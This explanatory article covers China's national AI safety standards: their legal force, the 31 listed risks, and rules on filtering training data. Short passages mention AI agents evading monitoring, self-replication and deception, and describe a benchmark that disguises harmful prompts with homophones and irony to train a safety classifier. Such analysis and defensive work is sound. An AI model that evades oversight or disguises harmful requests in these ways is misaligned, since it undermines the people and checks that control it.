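# National standards for AI safety: risk assessment, training-data filtering and data labelling

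## What a national AI safety standard is and how it binds

A national AI safety standard is a document in which a country's standards body sets technical requirements for building, testing or running AI systems, in order to limit the harm they cause. It may list the harms a developer must look for, restrict the data a model learns from, prescribe how workers label that data, and set the test score a model must reach before the public can use it. China has set numerical requirements for all of these steps. Its central text is GB/T 45654-2025, the "Basic Requirements" for the safety of generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025. It covers services that produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public, and it lists 31 risks that providers check for in their training data and their models' answers.

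The Basic Requirements is a recommended standard, so Chinese law does not oblige companies to follow it. Regulators nevertheless assess new services against it when providers register them, which gives it more influence in practice than its formal status suggests.

### Standards, laws and voluntary frameworks

A legislature passes laws, and courts or agencies can punish those who break them. A regulator issues binding rules under powers granted by law. A voluntary framework offers a shared vocabulary and advice, usually without a test that a company could pass or fail. A standard is often more specific than any of these, because the committee of engineers, officials and company staff who write it do so with measurement in mind, but it normally has no legal force of its own. *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs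 (FIIA), explains that a standard usually becomes binding when a government or regulator decides it is essential and writes it into legislation or regulation.

China's Standardization Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), defines standards as technical requirements that need to be uniform across agriculture, industry, services or social undertakings. It divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies must implement, and recommended ones, which the state only encourages them to adopt. China Justice Observer's *Standardization Law* summarises the law as barring anyone from making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard.

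A law can also give a standard legal force by referring to it. Xi and Liu (2026), in *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws*, examined how often Chinese cybersecurity law does this. Their database search found 1,488 standards on cybersecurity and information security, of which five were mandatory national standards. The Cybersecurity Law refers to standards in three articles, each time with the phrase "mandatory requirements of national standards", which covers only those five. Xi and Liu put the share of standards that laws refer to in this way at about 0.3%.

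Ministries name standards more freely in their own regulations, but these references can go out of date. A 2007 regulation still cites the 2006 editions of two standards, although new editions replaced them in 2019. Xi and Liu exclude rules about online content from their study, so their count does not measure AI content rules directly. The same legal reasoning still applies, so neither the GB/T prefix nor those three articles of the Cybersecurity Law make the Basic Requirements compulsory.

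Other jurisdictions have comparable instruments. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary frameworks, chiefly its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish international standards that are binding only when a contract or law requires them. The British standards body BSI describes one such standard, a proposed text on generative AI, on its page *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless an authority shows otherwise.

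### The Chinese ladder

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, produces most of the country's AI safety standards. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards and was preparing over 80 more, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The European Commission and European standards bodies fund SESEC to follow Chinese standardisation. TC260 also issues texts that rank below a national standard. The table lists the instruments from most to least binding.

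| Instrument | Issuer | Formal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Standardization Administration of China | Companies must comply | GB 45438-2025, on marking AI-generated content (in force) |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China | The state encourages use | The Basic Requirements (in force) |
| Technical document | TC260 | Guidance, often a stopgap until a national standard exists | TC260-003, the forerunner of the Basic Requirements (2024) |
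| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Guidance on applying laws and standards | A guide to hidden marks in AI-generated audio files (2025) |
| Governance framework | TC260, under the regulator's guidance | Non-binding statement of risks and countermeasures | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) |

Many readers confuse the second and third rows because the texts can look alike. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024), a newsletter article on the drafting of the Basic Requirements, describes TC260's technical documents as "quasi-standards" that industry can use while there is no national standard, and that often serve as preparatory material for one.

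The committee's secretariat, which the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs, issues practice guides. The series is meant to spread knowledge of standards and offer practical direction, according to the preface to TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2022), a draft guide on certifying cross-border transfers of personal data. Good experience with a guide can inform a later national standard, according to the notice accompanying TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2023), a guide to assessing data risks. In one example reported by SESEC, the secretariat released a draft practice guide on the security of internet-connected home cameras in March 2026, and a proposal for a national standard building on it followed within weeks.

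Sources sometimes label the same document differently. TC260 published TC260-005, a set of ethics guidelines for AI applications, in May 2026. Its number puts it in the same series as the technical document TC260-003, and the World Internet Conference (2026) quotes a description of TC260-005 as a "principle-based and reference technical document". But SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) calls it a practice guideline. The difference has no legal effect, since both types of document are guidance.

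The Governance Framework is the least binding of these documents. TC260 released version 1.0 in 2024, version 2.0 in 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists research institutes, companies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) among those who worked on the latest version. The CAC, the regulator that registers public generative AI services, guided the drafting. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and wider effects on society, and matches countermeasures to each. Its stated aim is consensus, so a company cannot violate it. The framework does shape later standards. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, TC260 published a plan in January 2025 of the standards it intended to write to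 put version 1.0 into practice.

China relies on these instruments partly because it has no comprehensive AI law. *China's draft standard on AI application security classification*, a China Briefing article for foreign businesses, reports that the government took such a law off its legislative agenda for 2025 and chose pilots, standards and targeted rules instead. It adds that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has obeyed binding legislation. China is the best place to study what AI safety standards do, because a regulator uses its standards to make decisions about real products, and because they give percentages, sample sizes and minimum numbers of test questions where frameworks elsewhere mostly describe processes.

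### One word for safety and security

The Basic Requirements has two English titles. TC260's title includes "Basic security requirements", while the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "Basic Safety Requirements". "Security" and "safety" both translate the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (freedom from accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection against attackers).

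In a note to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the translation of the final standard, the translators say they chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. The choice is reasonable but fits only part of the text. Providers must also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model) and guard against malicious inputs, which are security matters in English usage. The translators switch to "security" for such passages, and in one sentence of the introduction they use "Safety" in the title of one companion standard and "Security" in the title of the other.

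Much of what the standard covers fits neither "safety" nor "security" well in English. Its first group of risks includes incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. Chinese usage readily extends *anquan* to such content, which is why Xi and Liu state at the outset that they mean the security of systems and equipment, not of online ideology. English readers who expect an "AI safety standard" to contain rules about models escaping human control will find mostly rules about content and data. Titles are a weak guide, since TC260's English names use "safety" for its Governance Framework and "security" for the Basic Requirements.

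### The machine-learning terms

A generative AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set these values in stages. In pre-training, a language model processes enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next one slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. The result is a foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks.

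Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. Developers may train the model on thousands of questions with good answers, or have people or another model score its answers and then adjust its parameters to favour answers that score well. The Chinese standards use a term that literally means "optimisation training", so some translations use "optimized training data" and others use "fine-tuning data". The Basic Requirements defines training data as all data that serve directly as input for model training, which covers both pre-training and fine-tuning.

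Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching tags, categories or judgements to data, by hand or automatically. The Basic Requirements distinguishes functional labelling, which helps a model learn particular tasks, from safety labelling, which helps make its answers safer. A worker doing functional labelling might write a correct summary of a medical article, while one doing safety labelling might mark an answer as defamatory. English versions of the Chinese rules sometimes also use "labeling" for the notice telling users that AI made a picture or a text. A separate mandatory standard covers this marking of AI-generated content.

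A classification model sorts items into categories. It typically gives a web page or an answer *x* a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator flags everything with a score at or above a chosen threshold *t*. Lowering *t* catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly. Under the Basic Requirements, providers may use such models, alongside keyword lists and human review, to filter training data, check a model's answers and screen what users type.

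A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to answer. Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse certain questions, or put a separate filter in front of it to block them. Under the Basic Requirements, a service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out "illegal and unhealthy information", the standard's term for content showing any of the first 29 of its 31 risks. It must answer all other questions, so a provider cannot comply by having its model refuse every sensitive question.

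### From draft to standard

Work on the Basic Requirements began in June 2023, according to Geopolitechs. The following month, the CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, China's first binding rules on the technology. The measures are broad, and companies needed to know what the security assessment called for in Article 17 should contain.

TC260 published a first draft on 11 October 2023 and gave the public two weeks to comment. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, this draft already included the 31 risks and a 5% ceiling on illegal or harmful material in training data. TC260 drafted it as a technical document, according to SESEC, because companies urgently needed guidance on the Interim Measures and a technical document, unlike a national standard, does not require an open call for organisations to join the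 drafting. The main drafters explained the text to Chinese and foreign companies in closed sessions, where they took questions but no formal comments. A few of the foreign companies raised objections.

The final technical document, TC260-003, is dated 29 February 2024 and was published on 4 March. Despite its modest rank, its general provisions refer to requirements "that providers must follow". Under the document, reproduced in English in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), providers also had to carry out the assessment it set out when they filed a service with the authorities. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* highlights a clause, added after the October draft, on assessing the supply chain of chips and software.

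The draft national standard followed and was open for comment from 23 May to 22 July 2024. It kept most of TC260-003 but dropped a rule that anyone building on another company's foundation model had to use one registered with the authorities. That rule had in effect shut out foreign open models such as Meta's Llama 3, and Chinese companies and experts had objected to it. Geopolitechs reads the change as a concession to them. The draft also loosened the rule on suspending users. TC260-003 had called for action after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day, but the draft let providers set the number.

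The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the finished standard on 25 April 2025. TC260 posted the text on its website on 30 June, and the standard took effect on 1 November. The final text drops two parts of TC260-003: the supply-chain clause and the instruction for providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It adds sections on checking models for backdoors and on models that run on a user's own device.

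The layout also changed, which affects how strictly each rule applies. TC260-003 put the required sizes of keyword lists and test question banks in its numbered chapters. The Basic Requirements moves them to Appendix B, which is labelled "for reference", as is the list of risks in Appendix A. The main text uses "shall" for the 5% ceiling for a data source and for the requirement that at least 90% of sampled answers be free of the listed risks. In standards drafting, "shall" marks a condition of conformity and "should" a recommendation, so a provider that stores its safety-labelling data together with other data, against a "should", can still claim to conform. The appendices still matter for conformity, because the 90% rule relies on Appendix A for its risks and on Appendix B for its test method.

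The preface names 41 drafting organisations, 23 of them companies. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud had already helped to write TC260-003. DeepSeek and the phone maker Oppo joined for the national standard, while the model developers Zhipu, Baichuan and SenseTime were only on the earlier list. The rest are universities, laboratories and state bodies, including CESI, the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. All 41 are Chinese, although TC260 had issued an open call for drafters, which SESEC had seen as an opportunity for foreign companies. The firms that have to meet the thresholds therefore helped to set them, which probably makes the rules more workable but also gives the firms a chance to keep the thresholds easy to meet.

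Two companion standards came out in the same month and are also recommended standards in force. GB/T 45652-2025, the Training Data Specification, covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning, and GB/T 45674-2025, the Labelling Specification, covers data labelling. According to its introduction, the Basic Requirements "may be used in conjunction with" them. The only document it lists as indispensable to its use is a glossary of security terms, so a provider can conform to the Basic Requirements without adopting either companion standard. In December 2025, eight months after publication, CSET (2025) had found no public copy of either final text and was relying on drafts from April 2024.

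### The working group and the move to mandatory standards

Until 2026, TC260 did most of its AI work in a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies. On 20 March 2026 the committee announced a separate AI working group, WG9, and invited members. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026) records that only organisations with legal personality in China may join. These include the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms. SESEC counted 89 members in April, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for work on frontier risks, the severe harms that highly capable models might cause, before those harms occur. By the second meeting, in mid-May, the group had 16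 proposed national standards to discuss, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

Two of WG9's projects would be mandatory. One covers AI companions and other services that imitate human personalities. The CAC issued binding rules for such services in April 2026, and WG9's leaders expect the matching standard to be approved in April 2027. The other covers AI agents that operate software on a user's behalf. The CAC proposed it, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations and a means of emergency shutdown. SESEC reports that some participants oppose making it mandatory because the draft does not yet define an agent clearly and the technology is still changing. Companies have some room to interpret a vague definition in a recommended standard, but in a mandatory one the definition would determine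 which products they may sell.

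## The 31 safety risks in China's standard

The 31 risks in Appendix A of the Basic Requirements determine what counts as bad training data, what the test questions are about and which answers fail. The risks are in five groups, which follow the five points of Article 4 of the Interim Measures, the binding rules of 2023. Much of the wording also comes from there. So although the appendix is only "for reference", a binding rule already addresses most of the content it describes.

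| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| A.1 Violation of socialist core values (8) | (a) inciting subversion of state power or overthrow of the socialist system; (b) endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; (c) inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability; (d) promoting terrorism or extremism; (e) promoting ethnic hatred; (f) promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; (g) spreading false and harmful information; (h) anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit |
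| A.2 Discrimination (9) | By (a) ethnicity; (b) belief; (c) nationality; (d) regional origin; (e) gender; (f) age; (g) occupation; (h) health; (i) anything else |
| A.3 Commercial violations (5) | (a) infringing intellectual property; (b) breaching business ethics; (c) disclosing trade secrets; (d) using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition; (e) other commercial violations |
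| A.4 Violation of other people's rights (7) | (a) endangering physical or mental health; and violating rights to (b) one's likeness; (c) reputation; (d) honour; (e) privacy; (f) personal information; (g) other legitimate rights |
| A.5 Failure to meet the needs of services with higher safety requirements (2) | (a) gross inaccuracy, measured against scientific common knowledge or mainstream views; (b) unhelpful content, even without gross errors |

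The socialist core values are twelve official values, including prosperity, equality and patriotism. Providers look for the eight kinds of content in the table rather than assessing content against each value. "Honour" has a separate entry from reputation because in Chinese law it concerns formal titles and awards.

The last group is unusual because an answer can be wrong or useless without breaking any law. It applies only to services such as medical information, psychological counselling, automatic control and critical infrastructure. The 2025 text added financial information to the examples in TC260-003.

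In practice, the group also applies to services that aren't sensitive. The Labelling Specification (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification*, 2025) includes an example in which a user asks how to build a perpetual-motion machine. The good answer explains that thermodynamics makes such a machine impossible, while the bad one gives steps for designing and testing it. A note classes the bad answer as gross inaccuracy under Appendix A, although nothing in the example involves a sensitive service. The test question bank for any public service also covers all 31 risks, so an ordinary chatbot can fail for serious errors in physics.

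An unhelpful answer is apparently not always a safety failure. In another example, a user asks for an introduction to Beijing, and the bad answer recommends going to Nanjing instead. The note on why the answer is bad cites the Labelling Specification's own rule on usefulness and does not mention Appendix A.

### Which risks apply at which step

| Risks | Groups | Where providers use them |
|---|---|---|
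| 17 | A.1 and A.2 | The keyword list; the test questions that a model must refuse |
| 29 | A.1 to A.4 | Judging data sources; filtering training data; discarding batches of functional labelling; screening users' inputs; deciding which questions the model should refuse |
| 31 | All | The pass rate of answers; the main test question bank; classification models; safety labelling |

The 29 risks define "illegal and unhealthy information". TC260-003 had tied this term to an older regulation on online content, which names 11 kinds of illegal and 9 kinds of unhealthy information. The draft national standard dropped that link, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or Training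 Data Specification, uses the same 29 risks, which leave out inaccuracy and unhelpfulness. That is sensible for training data, since a novel or a forum thread can be wrong about physics and still help a model learn how people write.

The standard is not entirely consistent in its use of these subsets. To check its filtered data, a provider calculates the pass rate of a sample, but the standard's only definition of a pass rate counts all 31 risks. A provider that took this definition literally would have to count inaccurate web pages as failures, even though the filtering rule lets it keep them.

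Similarly, a model must refuse questions that obviously try to draw out any of the 29 risks, but the refusal test questions need to cover only 17. Those 17 don't include the risk in the Labelling Specification's example of a correct refusal, in which a user asks how to download pirated software and the model declines, citing copyright law.

The rule on safety labelling has become weaker. TC260-003 required labelling rules for all 31 risks ("shall"), whereas the Basic Requirements only recommends them ("should") and makes the check optional. The Labelling Specification is stricter and requires ("shall") the labelled data themselves to cover the main risks in Appendix A. A provider that adopts only the Basic Requirements can therefore omit some risks from its labelling and still conform.

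Bit Wise concludes from the prominence of A.1 and A.2 in the 2024 draft that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line". The refusal tests support this better than the keyword list does, because there is also a technical reason to leave commercial and personal harms out of a keyword list. Keywords can be used to detect a slogan or a slur, but not to determine whether a paragraph infringes copyright or an accusation is false. The 17 risks also include discrimination by age and occupation, which has little to do with protecting the Party.

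### How the list classifies harm

The list classifies content by the interest it harms: the state and social order, groups of people, businesses, individuals, or users who rely on a service. The classification does not depend on the likelihood or severity of the harm. The pass rate is (*n* − *f*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of sampled answers and *f* is the number that show at least one risk. A model with 100 failures in 1,000 answers reaches the required 90%, whether the failures are stereotypes about pensioners or incitement to terrorism. A.1 and A.2 have higher minimum numbers of test questions, which gives those risk groups more weight, but each failed answer counts the same.

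Some entries are much broader than others. One covers national security, national interests and the national image, so it could include both leaking military plans and mocking an official ceremony. Another combines violence with pornography, while privacy and personal information have separate entries. The minimum number of test questions applies to each entry, so a provider can meet it and still test a broad entry thinly.

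Four of the 31 risks are catch-alls, one at the end of every group except A.5, and the other 27 are specific. The broadest catch-all, in CSET's translation, is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which expands whenever the legislature or the government adds a prohibition. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), also calls the 31 the "main" (主要) risks, which implies that others exist.

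Entries also overlap. Suppose a user asks for a post about a named restaurant owner, and the model writes that she hides a hepatitis infection from her customers and that this is typical of people from her province. If the claim about her is false, the post damages her reputation and arguably spreads false and harmful information. If it is true, the post violates her privacy and her rights over personal information. Either way, the post disparages people for their health and regional origin. If a rival restaurant requested it, it may also breach business ethics.

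The overlap affects labelling and any count by category, but not the pass rate, because an answer that shows several risks still counts as one failure. The standard's definition of a classification model allows several categories per item, but there is no rule for choosing a category when a worker has to pick one. The choice can also determine which tests apply. For example, the Labelling Specification classes an answer that offers links to pirated software as an intellectual property violation, which is not one of the 17 risks in the refusal tests. The same answer would also fit the catch-all category for prohibited content, which is one of the 17.

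### Shared concerns and political control

Many of the 31 risks would be familiar to regulators elsewhere. CSET's introduction to its translation of TC260-003 lists algorithmic bias, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement as widely recognised concerns. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026), which proposes a common scale of values for generative AI, places bias, copyright and data leakage in its "universal" layer. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which compares government rules with company policies, maps five Chinese regulatory texts, including TC260-003, to 23 categories of a shared taxonomy. China's rules are more distinctive in their finer subdivisions, such as a separate risk for violating someone's rights over their image.

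Some risks that appear in Chinese rules but not in American ones are not political. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of test prompts based on risk categories, identifies several categories in Chinese rules that the 2023 US executive order on AI (revoked by President Trump in 2025) did not cover. They include adult and erotic content, defamation and the celebration of suffering. The models tested performed poorly on these categories.

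The political entries are all in A.1, but that group also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, which many countries restrict, so its heading doesn't reliably show which risks are specific to China. The entries on subversion, on national security and image, and on separatism and social stability directly protect the political order. Two more, on false and harmful information and on other prohibited content, can serve the same purpose, depending on who decides what is false or harmful. Most of the remaining 26 cover harms that rules outside China also address in some form. The five entries matter disproportionately because the standard's minimum number of keywords per risk is twice as high for A.1 as for A.2, and the other groups have no minimum.

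In its introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2024 draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, CSET describes the draft as aimed mainly at content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET's examples range from criticism of the Party's monopoly on power to bullying, defamation and copyright infringement. Most governments object to several of these, so the description hides the difference between ordinary legal harms and political censorship.

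### What the list leaves out

The list of 31 risks does not explicitly include help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or loss of human control. TC260-003, the earlier version, had a passage on deception, self-replication, malware and weapons, but it was in the general provisions, not the list, and the final standard dropped it. Bit Wise notes that TC260-003 gave no further detail on these dangers. Neither version therefore set a minimum number of test questions about them.

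A tester could still fail some dangerous answers under existing entries. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism, endangering health or prohibited content, and working malware might count as prohibited content. But a provider can meet the minimum for each of these entries by asking about extremist slogans and bad medical advice, without asking about weapons. *Seeking Human Security Consensus*, by contrast, includes help with cybercrime in its baseline layer of human safety, along with self-harm and the exploitation of minors. Appendix A covers self-harm and the exploitation of minors only through broader entries.

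Loss of control fits the list least well, because the entries describe content. A pass rate is based on a model's written replies to a set of questions, so it does not show whether the same model, working as an agent with access to a computer, would evade monitoring or break into another system. Each message the model wrote while doing so might look harmless. Finding out whether it would do these things requires tests of behaviour and capability. TC260's non-binding Governance Framework classifies risks more broadly, but the pass rate does not use that classification.

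### Arguments for and against a closed list

A closed list lets an inspector check whether a test question bank has enough questions on each risk, and lets a provider use the same list to prepare for that check. Both tasks would be harder under a general duty to prevent harm.

Researchers have built tests from the list. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), a Chinese benchmark, has the same 5 areas and 31 categories. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses the 5 areas for its test set, CNSafe.

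In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classification model on a scheme with the same five groups and 31 categories. They had a language model expand 20 keywords per category to about 80, then used these to collect about 480,000 texts from Quora, X and Weibo. Another model turned some of the texts into prompts. The researchers also rewrote prompts from real Chinese services to disguise harmful requests with homophones, allusions and irony. Four language models then voted on whether each prompt was safe, and a fifth broke ties and assigned the categories.

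The classifier reached an F1 score of 89.77 out of 100 on 51,745 test prompts, compared with about 77 for the next best model. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged items that are harmful and *R* is the share of harmful items that the model flags. This is good evidence that software can apply such a scheme at scale, but weaker evidence that it would agree with an inspector, because the labels came largely from other language models. Also, the classifier judged prompts, whereas the standard's pass rate is based on answers.

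Auditing is difficult mainly because the Basic Requirements names the 31 risks without defining them. Appendix B leaves providers to write their own procedures and criteria for recognising each one. Two companies can define harm to the national image differently and both report a pass rate of 90%. An auditor can verify that each company followed its own criteria, but the two figures are not comparable.

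A closed list can also become outdated. Under Appendix B, providers are to update keywords weekly and test questions monthly, so the material under each heading can keep up with events and, as Bit Wise points out, with changes in censorship directives. The headings change only with a new edition, and all 31 stayed the same between TC260-003 and the final standard. *JailBench* (2025), another Chinese benchmark, has 40 categories, which its researchers developed from the same standard with security and language experts. They evidently wanted finer distinctions, although a longer list does not necessarily catch more failures.

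Incentives are a more serious problem. A company that needs to pass an assessment has good reason to concentrate on the listed risks and little reason to spend money on dangers that cannot lower its score. This is more a reason to improve the list than to abandon it. The drafters could add entries for weapons and cyberattacks, each with its own minimum number of test questions, without making the list harder to audit.

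## Selecting and filtering training data under China's standards

Two recommended standards now in force cover training data for Chinese generative models. In the Basic Requirements, the State Administration for Market Regulation set limits on harmful content and rules on where data may come from. The Training Data Specification repeats most of these and adds detail on records, languages and fine-tuning. At each step, providers look for the 29 risks that count as illegal and unhealthy information.

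| Step | Who checks what | Limit | Size of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collection | The provider samples each source | At most 5% bad content | Not fixed |
| After collection | The provider samples the collected data from each source | At most 5% bad content | Not fixed |
| Before training | The provider filters the data | No number | All data |
| Assessment by hand | People check the filtered data | Pass rate of at least 96% | At least 4,000 items per type of data |
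| Assessment by software | Keywords or classification models check the filtered data | Pass rate of at least 98% | At least 10% of each type of data |

The data can be text, images, audio or video, and either the provider or an outside body can assess it. The first three steps are in the main text of the Basic Requirements, which uses the word "shall" for them. The last two are only in Appendix B, which is for reference, but they are the standard's only numerical test of whether the filtering worked.

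### The 5% limit on each source

Before collecting data from a source, which can be a domain name, a supplier or an open dataset, the provider checks a random sample for illegal or unhealthy information. If more than 5% of the sample contains such information, the provider must not collect from that source. The provider samples the data again after collection, and must not train on any data from the source if the share exceeds 5%. The second test can catch problems that the first one missed, for instance when the crawler (the program that downloads web pages) reached parts of a site that were not in the first sample.

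The standard does not define the unit to count. One abusive reply in a forum thread of 200 posts makes the whole thread a bad item if the provider counts threads, but only 0.5% of the content if it counts posts. The result also depends on how large a source is. If an open dataset combines 100 websites of equal size, 95 with 2% bad content and five with 50%, the average is 4.4%. The dataset therefore passes as one source, although five of its websites would fail on their own.

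The standard also sets no minimum sample size, which is a bigger gap. If a share *p* of a source is bad, the probability of finding exactly *k* bad items in a random sample of *n* is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The chance that the source passes is the sum of these probabilities for every *k* from 0 to 5% of *n*.

| True share of bad content | Chance of passing with 100 items | Chance of passing with 1,000 items |
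|---|---|---|
| 4% (should pass) | 79% | 95% |
| 7% (should fail) | 29% | 0.6% |
| 10% (should fail) | 6% | Practically zero |

A provider that samples 100 items will therefore accept a source with 7% bad content almost three times in ten, and will wrongly reject a source with 4% about one time in five. Testing again after collection helps, because the 7% source passes both tests only about 8% of the time if both samples have 100 items and are independent. But the standard has no rule against drawing a new sample after a failure, and a provider that tries a test three times has a 64% chance of passing the 7% source at least once. An assessor could easily miss this, because under Appendix B assessors read at least 10% of the provider's test records and do not sample the sources again.

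A minimum sample size would fix much of this, but checking 1,000 pages by hand from each of 100,000 domains would mean reading 100 million pages. Providers can instead use keywords or classification models for these tests, and for a large web crawl they have little choice.

### Records of where data came from

The provider also needs to show that it was allowed to take the data. The rules depend on where the data came from, and Appendix B gives a minimum check for each source.

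| Origin | What the provider needs | What the assessor samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Compliance with the open-source licence, or a document authorising use | 10% of the datasets |
| Data the provider collected or produced | Collection records, and nothing that others have clearly refused to let it collect | 1,000 items for their records, then 100 of those for refusals |
| Purchased data, or data from a partner | A valid contract, the supplier's commitments and evidence on origin, quality and safety, and the provider's own review of these | 10% of the transaction records |
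| Users' inputs | A record of the user's authorisation | 10% of the data, or 1,000 items |

A website operator can refuse collection through the robots protocol, a file on the site that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Individuals can refuse collection of their personal information. The check for such refusals can easily miss violations. If 1% of a crawl came from forbidden pages, a sample of 100 items would contain none of them 37% of the time, and the provider would pass.

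The Basic Requirements treat content downloaded through links in an open dataset as data the provider collected itself, so the rules on collection records and refusals apply. Some open datasets consist of links to images or pages, and a provider might otherwise argue that the dataset's licence covers whatever it downloads through them.

To train on users' inputs, a provider needs a record of authorisation, which suggests that users must agree first. But a separate clause only requires the provider to tell users prominently that it trains on their inputs and to offer an easy way to opt out, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen. The standard does not specify whether accepting the terms of service and not opting out counts as authorisation.

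Providers must also use several sources for each language and each type of data. If they use foreign data, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. CSET notes that the Chinese word for "foreign", *jingwai*, also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The standard doesn't give a reason for this rule, but a likely aim is to stop foreign accounts of Chinese politics and history from dominating what a model learns. It also sets no ratio, so an assessor can only judge whether the mix within a training batch looks reasonable.

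### Keywords and classification models

Before training, the provider filters all the remaining data. Manual spot checks are one permitted method, but people see only the sampled items, so a provider with a large corpus has to rely mainly on keywords and classification models.

Appendix B recommends a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the provider can decide how to distribute the other 7,500. The library should be updated at least once a week. New keywords help screen what users type and filter data for the next round of training, but they don't change what a model has already learned.

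Keyword matching takes little enough computation to run on every document, but it is crude. A list of extremist slogans will flag a recruitment leaflet, a news report on the group and a court judgment against its members, and will miss a text that replaces the slogan with a homophone. A classification model can use the surrounding words to distinguish these cases, though it also flags some acceptable texts and misses some harmful ones.

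In a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, 3% are bad. A classification model flags 90% of the bad documents and 2% of the good ones, and the provider deletes every flagged document.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 27,000 | 19,400 | 46,400 |
| Remaining | 3,000 | 950,600 | 953,600 |

The share of bad documents falls from 3% to 0.31%, but about 42% of the deleted documents are harmless. Good documents vastly outnumber bad ones, so even a low error rate on them produces many wrong deletions. Many of the wrongly deleted documents probably resemble harmful ones, such as histories of a war or advice for victims of abuse, because a classifier makes most of its mistakes on such texts.

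More generally, if *b* is the share of bad documents, *r* the share of them that the filter catches and *f* the share of good documents it wrongly removes, the share of the remaining documents that are bad is *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]. This formula is the best argument for rejecting bad sources before filtering. With the same classifier, a source with 30% bad content would still have 4.2% after filtering, more than 13 times the share in the example. The drawback is that a source with 6% bad content must be rejected entirely, even though the filter could clean it quite well.

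Classifier errors also distort the source test. If a source's true share of bad content is *p*, the same model would flag 0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) of it. That exceeds 5% once *p* is above about 3.4%, so the provider would reject some sources that comply. The provider could correct for this by measuring its classifier's error rates on hand-checked data, but the standard does not require it to.

### Checking the filtered data

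For the manual check, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data. The 96% threshold allows up to 160 bad items in 4,000, so a corpus with 5% bad content would pass only about 0.2% of the time. Precision depends on sample size and hardly at all on corpus size, so 4,000 items are enough for a billion documents as well as for a million.

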